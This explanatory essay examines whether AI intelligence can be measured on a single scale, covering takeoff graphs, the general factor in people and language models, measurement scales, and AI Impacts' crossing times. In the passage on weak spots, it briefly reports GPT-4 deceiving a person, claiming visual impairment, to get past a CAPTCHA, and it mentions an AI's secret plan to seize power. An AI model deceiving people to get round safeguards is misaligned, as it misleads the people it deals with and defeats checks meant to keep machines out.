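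The choice of weights also affects when A overtakes B. Suppose A improves steadily until, ten years later, it has D's scores. With equal weights, A is ahead of B from the start. If planning counts for half, A overtakes B after a little more than two and a half years. A doesn't dominate B until about year eight. A forecast that AI will pass the human level in year three therefore depends heavily on the weights, while a forecast that it will happen within ten years is right on all three standards.

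The machine never resembles B during those ten years. By the time its planning score reaches 60, it scores 94 in mathematics and 88 in writing, which illustrates Schneider's point about strict AGI.

### Larger than a human

In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly with a real case of dominance. A baseball centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit accurately and hard. Felten wrote that every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than he is, because each is far better at every one of these skills. Intelligence could also have many dimensions, and one mind could still be ahead in all of them. Felten thought that if machine intelligence stayed a bundle of separate abilities, machines would pass us gradually, one dimension at a time, rather than at a single moment.

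One of his readers objected that we know which skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them objectively, and asked whether we can do the same for intelligence. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have checked that a machine dominates us, because nobody can check every ability without a list of them, and Kelly thought many components of thinking were still undiscovered. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a machine could dominate us. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that if AGI means performing all tasks at the level of a human expert, the definition stays coherent even when a system's abilities are very uneven, though that system hasn't met it yet.

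One reply is a spoof paper dated 1 April, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), which offers seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a person. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it could refer to height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Since there are infinitely many such measures, any future machine will surely be larger than us on some and smaller on others. According to a footnote, lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

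Daniel Reeves used the parody in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post in his newsletter, AGI Friday. He had been defending a line like Yudkowsky's, and readers had pointed out how uneven AI's abilities are. Reeves agreed that intelligence has many facets and that the line was a simplification. He thought this made it hard to say when AI would pass us, just as it is hard to name the exact day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, even though the child eventually does.

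The parody is a good answer to the argument that "smarter than humans" must be meaningless because there are many measures of intelligence. A container ship is longer, taller, wider and heavier than a person, so we can call it larger without choosing a measure. A weather balloon has much more volume than a person but weighs much less, so we have to choose between volume and weight to say which is larger. Size, like intelligence, gives only a partial ranking, and we still find it useful.

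Size is an easier case than intelligence, though. It has a few agreed physical measures, and two people who take them will get the same results. Intelligence has no such short list. Geometry also ties the measures of size together. If a machine doubles in height but keeps its shape and materials, its weight goes up eightfold, so a machine that keeps growing will soon be larger than us in every way. Nothing similar guarantees that a machine that gets much better at mathematics will get better at planning. Container ships also already exist, while many critics of takeoff doubt that anyone will ever build a machine that is ahead of us in everything.

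The parody is also a weaker reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel than to Kelly, because they say that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary, and a single score for general largeness would be arbitrary too. The joke about the logarithm of girth works because nobody could defend that formula over many others. If someone drew a graph of the "largeness" of machines over time, we would want to know whether the axis was in metres or tonnes, and it is reasonable to ask the same sort of question about a takeoff graph.

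### Does a machine have to be better at everything?

Even chimpanzees may be better than us at some mental tasks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this the core of his answer to Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Chimpanzees probably recall sequences of digits better than we do, and short-term memory is an important part of intelligence, so by Kelly's reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" is meaningless too. Russell called this cold comfort to the chimpanzees, who survive only because we allow it. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), admired the example for showing that Kelly's argument proves too much, and was sorry that Russell had left out the supersized machines.

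Kelly could accept the conclusion, since he says something very similar about squirrels. But what happens to chimpanzees would still depend on our ability to plan, cooperate and build things, and hardly at all on their memory for digits. If we ask who will control the forest, we know roughly which abilities to count. Weighting them is much less arbitrary for a particular effect like this than for intelligence in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, because they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments we are interested in. Russell accepts that it is meaningless to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with that of Google's search engine.

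Reeves made the same concession about chimpanzees, which causes a problem for his definition of AGI as the point at which we can no longer identify ways in which AI is less capable than humans. By that standard, humans have not yet reached the level of chimpanzees, because we can still identify ways in which we are less capable than they are. His argument about danger depends on a much weaker claim, that AI could reshape the world as we do when we irrigate deserts or wipe out diseases.

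*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives a more exact example of large effects without dominance, using a model economy with 14 workers. Six coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six writers score the reverse. Two coordinators score 1 for both but are very good at helping others work together. A firm's productivity depends partly on the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills. That mean is 1.8 for a coder working alone and 5 for a team with equal numbers of coders and writers. The coordinators come last on any test of individual skill, but in a well-run firm they earn more than coders could without writers.

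Imas and colleagues then add an AI that matches the average person working alone. Human teams still outperform it, and all 14 people keep their jobs. But the specialists' wages fall by about 30 per cent, because firms can make unlimited copies of the AI for the price of the computing, and the extra output lowers prices.

In another version, the AI scores 4 for both coding and writing and gradually gets better at coordinating with other workers. It dominates nobody, because the coders are still better at coding, the writers at writing and the coordinators at coordination. But once firms staffed only by AI become cheaper than firms staffed only by people, all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once. Dominance doesn't guarantee that they lose their jobs either. In a version where the AI has just passed every human at all three abilities, the coders and writers still find work in a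 small market, because they are cheap enough to be worth hiring.

Imas and colleagues stress that these are not forecasts, and they chose the numbers to make the mechanisms easy to see. We can't use the example to predict what will happen to real jobs, but it does show that "AI will not change much" doesn't follow from "AI will not be better than us at everything".

Kenny Easwaran helped Reeves work out his argument but disagreed with him about weak spots. In a comment under Reeves's post, he predicted that however skilled AI systems become, they will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb to us and are bad for them. They may learn to avoid the tasks they do badly, as people learn to switch on the light before walking into a dark room, but a system that attempts something really big will run into some of those tasks anyway. Easwaran thought AI would still be a danger to humanity,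 but that the danger would look weirder than in most stories, where the AI solves every problem smoothly.

How much a weak spot matters probably depends on the task. A secret plan to seize power could fail because of one stupid mistake, especially if people were looking out for it. Mistakes matter less in the search for new drugs, where a system could transform medicine with one good molecule even after proposing a thousand useless ones.

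A system can also sometimes get help with what it does badly. Schneider mentions that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep machines out, by hiring a person to solve it. It told the person that it was visually impaired.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for some weaknesses, since it only requires better-than-human performance in "virtually all" domains. A superintelligence could therefore exist even if Kelly is right that no machine will ever do everything better than we do.

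## Whether abilities rise together

Bostrom's "virtually all" domains cover many abilities, and one word for all of them is useful only if they tend to go together. Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) argues that they do. He was arguing against the idea that arguments about an intelligence explosion require Platonism, here meaning a belief in some pure essence of intelligence.

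### Tyson and the grandmother

Alexander thinks ordinary concepts are bundles of useful correlations. Someone who says that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and a grip test. Each of these claims can be split into smaller ones, such as who would win a particular grip test on a particular date. We don't list them all because the list is endless and the claims are nearly always true or false together.

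The shorthand fails when some of the smaller claims are true and others are false. Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing but lose to him at lifting weights, and insisting that one of them was objectively stronger would be taking the word too far. Alexander also says that "strength" would be a worthless concept if arm strength had no correlation at all with grip strength, and neither had any with winning fights.

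He then applies the same argument to intelligence. Einstein was smarter than a toddler because he was better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and learning how machines work. There may be no answer to whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven, who was worse at physics but better at composing.

This works only if mental abilities correlate. Alexander's example is the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where he puts the correlation between verbal and mathematics scores at 0.72. He compares this with a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. A correlation of 0 means two scores have no tendency to rise together, and 1 means they rise in perfect step. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means that, of two students picked at random, the one who is better at mathematics is also better at the verbal test about 76 per cent of the time.

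The SAT is a favourable example, since the average correlation in people across a wide range of mental tests is only about 0.45 to 0.50. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives this figure. At that level, whichever of two people scores higher on one test also scores higher on another about two times in three. Alexander accepts that the links are loose, and mentions that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. That is low for the best player in the world if chess and IQ measure the same thing, but very high for someone picked only for chess.

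Alexander extends the argument to animals and machines. Humans beat chimps and cows at both halves of the SAT, and GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both. He explains the pattern in AI by what computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that general learning systems with more computing power and data keep beating clever attempts to program understanding into machines by hand. If bigger systems are better at a very wide range of tasks, abilities will rise together as people build bigger ones. One of those systems might eventually be better than us at designing chips, which would make still bigger systems possible. Alexander compares this to a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it and become stronger still. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, but not that one will happen.

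He would keep the word "intelligence" if abilities showed any clear positive correlation. It is harder to say how much we can infer from the correlations that exist.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists have since found the same tendency in many countries and with many sets of tests. They summarise it with a statistical quantity called the general factor, or *g*.

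A researcher gives a set of tests to a large group of people and calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. A computer then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. The share of variance it explains is the proportion of all the differences in scores that we could predict from that total alone.

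If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 give 55 per cent. Ten unrelated tests still give 10 per cent, and five give 20 per cent, so a share means little unless we know how many tests went into it. Factor analysis, a closely related method, excludes the variation specific to each test and would give 50 per cent for the ten correlated tests.

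*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports, in a review of older research, that in people the first component typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. The rest comes from narrower abilities, such as stored knowledge or skill at new kinds of problem, and from the quirks of individual tests. The first component is fairly robust, since versions of it from quite different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. It also helps to predict people's education, job performance and health.

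Correlations of this size make minds much easier to rank. If every pair of ten abilities correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the chance that one of two random people was better at all ten would be about 18 per cent, compared with about 0.2 per cent if the abilities were unrelated. In most pairs, each person would still be better at something, as with Einstein and Beethoven.

Psychologists disagree about whether a single cause lies behind *g*. Spearman thought that all the tests drew on something like "mental energy", and Arthur Jensen later suggested the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations could come from overlap between the tests. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent processes, and each test draws on a random 50. Two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5.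 A set of these tests would have a strong general factor, even though nothing in the mind corresponds to general ability.

On another account, abilities help each other develop, as when a larger vocabulary makes reading easier and reading enlarges the vocabulary. If Thomson's theory or this one is right, *g* is a summary, like a share-price index, which goes up when most companies do well but doesn't make them do well.

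The dispute has carried over to AI. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), which objects to calling some language models "more intelligent" than others, traces the argument back to Spearman and Thomson and finds little consensus since. Alexander's defence holds whichever side is right, because a summary is enough for a shorthand. But the dispute does affect prediction, because if a single cause lies behind all the abilities, a machine with more of it should also be better at things nobody has tested. If *g* only summarises how tests overlap in human brains, we don't have that reason to expect the same of a machine that works differently.

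### The general factor in language models

Researchers can run the same calculation on AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, as a test. Ilić and Gignac did this with language models and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, well above the human figure. If ten abilities all correlated that strongly, one of two randomly chosen models would beat the other on all ten about 38 per cent of the time. Another early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found a lower average of 0.56 and three factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning and text prediction.

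Most of the newer studies find one strong factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer used five, covering general knowledge, advanced science, coding and two levels of mathematics. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked at 19 kinds of puzzle, including tests of logic, sarcasm and sports knowledge. *AGC-Bench* (2026) also reports a single factor across six creative domains, which remained after the researchers removed the effect of a reasoning test.

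| Study | Models | Tests | Share explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance the tests share |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |

The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. A more varied set of tests also seems to lower the percentage. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, including tests of computer use, games and video as well as mathematics and code. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component of the index's underlying data explains only about half the variance.

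The second component in that data was weak but interpretable. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also found abilities that didn't move together. It studied more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and separated a general factor from a specific factor for each benchmark. Training that improved the specific skill of following instructions was associated with worse results on the specific skill of "soft" reasoning. When models were ranked by the general factor, only one model in the original top 1 per cent stayed there, although about 90 per cent of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth.

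Krakauer goes further and argues that specialised skills trade off against each other beneath the general factor. After he removed the first component from his five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the average would be about −0.25 even without any trade-off. The first component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero. If some are positive, others have to be negative. The exceptions are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with coding, though with only 19 models these groupings could easily change.

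Even the number of factors can depend on how a researcher prepares the scores. Kearns first found one dominant factor. After he rescaled the scores with an S-shaped curve and added each model's size to the analysis, he found three factors, which explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. He suggests that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. However, he got nearly the same split, 41, 37 and 14 per cent, when he rescaled the scores without adding size, which changed only the spacing between them.

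Kearns and Hardy and colleagues used the same public leaderboard as Sha and Zhao, so their results don't independently confirm each other. That leaderboard closed in March 2025 and covered only openly available models, many of them variants of a few originals. Near-copies may matter less than one would expect, though. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models, tried three ways of removing duplicates, which left 2,415, 1,599 or 591 models, and got very similar results each time.

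### Where the correlation might come from

Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release date has a similar effect in samples of AI models. Epoch AI warns in another analysis that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that span long periods correlate more strongly.

Krakauer checked for this by subtracting each benchmark's straight-line trend over time. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, which is still large. He also compared models of roughly the same age. The share was 92 per cent among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven from the following six months. He takes the drop as a sign that companies had begun to specialise. That is possible, but seven models are very few, and correlations also weaken when models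 get close to full marks on a test.

Size can have the same effect as age. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between his puzzles dropped from 0.64 to 0.48. The effect of size is an artefact if we are asking whether models have a general ability apart from their size. But if we are asking whether abilities rise together when companies build bigger models, it is part of the answer, and Alexander's argument predicts it.

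The choice of tests is a more serious worry. Ilić and Gignac had no test of spatial ability, and their three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly the same test. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this may have inflated the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave a few models a test of abstract picture puzzles and found a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Including more tests like that one would probably weaken the general factor.

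Models also learn from overlapping internet text, and companies train them with well-known benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI describes two worlds in which the scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want them all. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in Claude, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

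Benchmark scores could rise quickly in either world, but the two differ in which abilities an intelligence explosion would improve. In the deep world, an AI that made its successor better at AI research would probably also make it better at biology and persuasion. In the contingent world, those abilities would need separate work and could lag far behind.

### People and machines on one scale

Finding one general factor among people and another among language models doesn't put people and models on a common scale. For a common scale, a test has to measure the same thing in the same way in both groups, a condition that psychologists call measurement invariance. It requires that test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to.

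Suppose a teacher gives a mathematics test in English to one class in London and another in Paris, and the Paris pupils lose marks because they misread some questions. Say a London pupil's score is 20 + 0.8 × ability, and a Paris pupil's is 0.8 × ability. A London pupil with ability 50 and a Paris pupil with ability 75 both score 60. The scores rank pupils correctly within each class but not between classes, and testing more pupils in either class would not reveal the problem.

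The differences can be much larger between people and machines. People who can repeat long strings of digits tend to be better at reasoning too, so a digit test is some evidence of a person's general ability. A voice recorder can repeat a million digits and can't reason at all. This is the statistical part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubt about giving IQ tests to language models.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared people and models more directly by giving three adapted psychological tests to ten models and to groups of nine or eleven people. In one test, the player opens boxes to look for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can't contain one. People who relied on memory scored about 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version, and people who could see their earlier moves got nearly full marks. The models could see all their earlier moves, yet several scored close to zero. When the researchers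 added a text description to the picture, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information about the game.

In another test, the player completes an abstract pattern. People got about 44 per cent right when the patterns were strings of symbols, while people in an earlier study got 81 per cent right with pictures. The models generally did better with symbols than with pictures. Both versions are meant to test the same ability, but the models would be much higher relative to the human line on a graph that used symbols than on one that used pictures.

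The same researchers found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models. A strong general factor can therefore exist among machines whose strengths and weaknesses are very unlike ours.

The mismatch varied by model. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro tended to do badly on the same versions of the tests as people. Their patterns of scores correlated with the human pattern at 0.72 and 0.79, about as closely as one person's pattern matched another's. The correlation was near zero or negative for the other eight models. Perhaps models become more like people in this respect as they improve, but two models out of ten are weak evidence for a trend.

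Some of the unevenness appeared within a single task. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the box game, but its results varied widely across three identical runs. When models had to write their own answers to the symbol puzzles instead of choosing from eight options, GPT-5's score rose from 54 to about 61 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56 to about 39 per cent. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed some of the gaps.

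The lack of a common scale would matter less if a machine outperformed every person on every test. As long as machines do better than people on some tests and worse on others, the height of the human line on a takeoff graph depends on which tests the person drawing it chose.

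## What the height and shape of the curve mean

If everyone agreed on the tests, and therefore on how to rank every mouse, person and machine, they could name the year in which a machine passed the human line. They still couldn't say whether the curve was steep at that point, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart its members are.

### Temperature and chess

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how much information their numbers carry. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Someone who tests five baths by hand can number them 1 to 5 from coldest to hottest, but 3, 10, 11, 40 and 900 would record the same ranking. On an interval scale the differences between numbers are also meaningful, and on a ratio scale the ratios are too.

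Fahrenheit and Celsius are interval scales. The rise from 0°F to 45°F is as big as the rise from 45°F to 90°F, and in Celsius both are rises of 25 degrees. But a day at 90°F isn't twice as hot as a day at 45°F. In Celsius the same two days are at 32.2° and 7.2°, which would make the warmer one about four and a half times as hot. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* uses temperature to illustrate a general point, that science has little use for statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because its zero is the lowest possible temperature. In kelvins, the warmer day is about 9 per cent hotter.

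Multiples are easiest to understand for lengths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Euclid held that one line measures another when the second is a whole multiple of the first. Anyone can check this by laying copies of the short line end to end. Nobody knows a similar way to check how many times more intelligent Einstein was than a mouse.

Chess players' Elo ratings form an interval scale, so only the gap between two ratings predicts anything. A player who is 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, counting a draw as half a point each. Adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change none of the predictions, so a player rated 2400 isn't twice as good as one rated 1200.

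The same facts also fit on a ratio scale if we replace each rating with a number that grows tenfold for every 400 points. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a page by the research group AI Impacts, lists a typical beginner's rating as about 800 and the highest human rating on record as Magnus Carlsen's 2882. On the new scale, which measures odds, Carlsen is about 160,000 times as strong as the beginner. That is close to the figure for Tim Urban's machine, which was "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". Carlsen's number has a definite meaning, and it describes only a great player facing a novice. Readers can't tell whether Urban's number describes something stranger, because it has no unit.

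The features of a takeoff graph differ in what they need from the vertical axis:

| What the graph appears to show | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| The machine is above the human line | Ordinal |
| The year in which it crossed the line | Ordinal |
| The time between two defined events | Ordinal |
| This year's gain was bigger than last year's | Interval |
| Einstein is closer to the village idiot than to a mouse | Interval |
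| Intelligence grew by 10 per cent, or doubled | Ratio |

### One history, three curves

Imagine an AI system that takes the same kind of exam every year. At first it gets every question wrong. A year later it makes one mistake in every two questions, then one in four, one in eight and one in sixteen. People make one mistake in four. Here are three ways to score it:

| Year | Questions per mistake | Base-2 logarithm of that number | Share of answers right |
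|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 (human mark) | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.94 |

A graph of the first score looks like an explosion. The second score counts how many times the system has halved its error rate, and its graph is a straight line. The third score is the fraction of questions the system answers correctly, and its graph levels off as if progress were running out.

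All three scores put the years in the same order. In all three, the system reaches the human mark in year 2 and gets down to one mistake in sixteen in year 4. A reader can use any of the graphs to find how much time people will have between those two events, but will get a different answer from each about whether progress is speeding up.

None of the three curves is the true one, because the word "intelligence" is too vague to settle which to use. A teacher who marks the exam may care about the share of right answers. An engineer who wants the system to carry out a long chain of steps may care more about how far it gets before making a mistake.

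### Rescaling the explosion

Chalmers sees this problem in his own version of Good's argument. He admits that if the argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

His suggested definition of superintelligence, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, shows how this can happen. In the exam example, if the mouse scores one question per mistake and the best human scores four, the human is three points above the mouse. Superintelligence then begins at 7, which the machine reaches between years 2 and 3. On the logarithmic scale the human is two points above the mouse, so superintelligence begins at 4, which the machine reaches in year 4. On the third scale it would begin at 1.5, but that scale stops at 1, so no machine could be superintelligent, however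 few mistakes it made.

Chalmers also considers multiples instead of distances. Each machine would be better than its maker by a fixed ratio, and superintelligence would be a fixed multiple of the human level, such as 100 times. If each generation is 10 per cent better than the last, 49 generations are enough. But multiples also depend on the scale. In the example, 100 times the human level is 400 questions per mistake, which the machine passes in year 9 if its progress continues. On the logarithmic scale, 100 times the human level is 200, which the machine reaches in year 200.

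His remedy is to allow only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence, so that the conclusion still means what people ordinarily mean by AI far beyond the human level. This would exclude a scale on which nothing can be far above us. It probably can't choose between the other two scales, since Hofstadter and Yudkowsky both had firm intuitions about where to put Einstein and still disagreed. A description of what the machine can do is safer than a distance or a multiple, because the date on which a machine meets the description is the same on every scale. (Chalmers has another version of the argument that replaces intelligence with specific abilities, but a proportionate gain in an ability needs a scale as well.)

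### How fast, and how much of what?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea, and attacks the growth claims instead. He says that a singularity forecast has to name a quantity and claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a break in human history.

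"Accelerating" can mean growing by larger amounts or by larger percentages. A rise from 1 to 2 to 3 is steady in absolute terms, while a rise from 1 to 2 to 4 is steady in relative terms. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate, so it accelerates only in absolute terms. It can also be quite slow. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years.

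Many writers therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The pattern is the same as in Chalmers's speed explosion, except that each doubling takes seven-twelfths as long as the one before instead of half as long.

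A curve that reaches infinity in 18 months is still only a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition. The infinity also depends on the scale. If intelligence starts at 1 and we plot 1 minus 1/intelligence, the curve climbs steadily, flattens a little and reaches 1 in month 18. The infinity and the sharp rise before it disappear, but the date stays the same.

Bostrom's general equation has the same problem with units:

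Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose engineers do the same work on the exam system every year. Whether recalcitrance rises or falls then depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Measured in questions per mistake, recalcitrance halves each year, so the system keeps getting easier to improve. On the logarithmic scale, recalcitrance stays the same, and on the scale of right answers, it doubles each year.

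Thorstad expects AI to get harder to improve, because researchers usually use up the easy ideas first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, although companies spent enough to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

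The drug figures have a fairly natural unit, but the chip figure counts every doubling as the same amount of progress, whether it adds a few thousand transistors or a few billion. If we count transistors instead, a given amount of research added more than 100,000 times as many in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad's argument is still reasonable if takeoff depends on the number of doublings, but he would have to defend that assumption.

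His point about bottlenecks doesn't depend on any such choice. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole computation would get at most ten times faster, and they could check this by timing it.

He also warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep. A 1960 model fitted hyperbolic growth to the world's population and predicted that it would be infinite by 2026, but the population is now a little over 8 billion. Although population is clearly defined, the precise vertical axis did not make the forecast reliable.

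### Thirty-three million times more intelligent

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, Thorstad writes, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years. He asks anyone who accepts this to explain what notion of intelligence makes it true. They should also explain why intelligence in that sense would bring a proportional gain in the ability to design AI, or the godlike powers that people expect of a machine a thousand times more intelligent than we are.

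This is a strong objection to takeoff stories that use multiples. Anyone who accepts the 33 million figure has to accept that a huge rise in "intelligence" has already happened, and that for most of the period it produced machines far less capable than a child at most things. The same increase can be described as 25 doublings, and neither number measures how much better computers became at anything.

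Thorstad thinks performance has grown much more slowly than hardware. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of underground oil. Computing power grew exponentially in all of them, but performance rose at best in a straight line.

For chess and Go, however, the straight line is in Elo points, and Elo is a logarithmic scale of odds. On AI Impacts' figures, the best chess programs went from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006. That is an average of 43 points a year, which means their odds against a fixed opponent doubled about every 2.8 years. Thorstad invites his opponents to find a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning at chess are such a measure. But they don't meet his other demand, since doubling a program's odds at chess gives no reason to think it has become twice as good at designing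 AI.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Whether the village idiot stands close to Einstein, as on Yudkowsky's line, depends on what the distances measure.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes two possible measures of intelligence: how well people perform, and how much effort it would take to build a machine that performs as well. By the first measure, people are often far apart. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts adds that such gaps may come partly from learning, or from skills that have little to do with general ability.

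The average chess player is rated about 1500, which is 700 points above a beginner but nearly 1,400 below Carlsen. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum post, argues that in many mental tasks the typical practitioner is likewise much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. The post also suggests that the best human chess players are closer to perfect play than to the typical player. This may be true, since the top program in 2020 was rated only 676 points above Carlsen's record, but nobody knows how high ratings can go.

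The effort needed to build a machine matters more for takeoff. People who use Yudkowsky's line often reason that human brains are nearly identical in design, so an AI that matches the dullest human will need only a small improvement to match the cleverest. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, thinks this is a mistake. She imagines a yard of similar-looking rocket cars with very different top speeds. Their owner is building a car from scratch and expects it to go very fast soon after it matches the slowest of them. But the slowest may be a rocket car with a broken fuel tank, which already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. A homemade car that matches its speed lacks much of that work.

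Clever people may likewise be better copies of the same design. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in intelligence even if the design were hard to improve. Grace also points out that a dead brain closely resembles a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, but that was no sign that it would soon reach the level of a living one.

Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that the explanation by mutations did not fully resolve the original puzzle, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the difference between that person and Einstein. Grace's argument shows that the similarity of human brains is poor evidence that the human range is narrow, but it doesn't show that the range is wide.

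History provides better evidence. AI Impacts has worked out how long AI took to cross the human range in several tasks. Besides the chess page, it has Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), about a strategy video game, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), about sorting photographs into categories.

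| Task | Time to reach the bottom of the range | Time to cross it | Top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years | Best human |
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years | Best human |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 21 years | High professional |
| ImageNet | Over 14 years | 3 years | Trained human |

AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at English draughts, according to AI Impacts (2020). Automated diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, started just below expert level and still took about ten years to reach it, according to the group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

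Only ImageNet looks much like Yudkowsky's line, with a long approach to the human range and a quick crossing. The board games are strong evidence against the idea that AI will always cross that range quickly. They are weaker evidence about how wide the range is compared with the gap below it. Mice can't play chess, as Alexander remarked, so a chess scale has no stretch from mouse to human, and a person who has just learned the rules is near the bottom.

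The crossing times also depend on what counts as crossing. Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts dates the crossing to 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating, because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. Using 1997 would cut the 49 years to 40. Crossing times depend on how much money, talent and hardware people put into the problem, too, and they could shrink a great deal if AI systems did the research.

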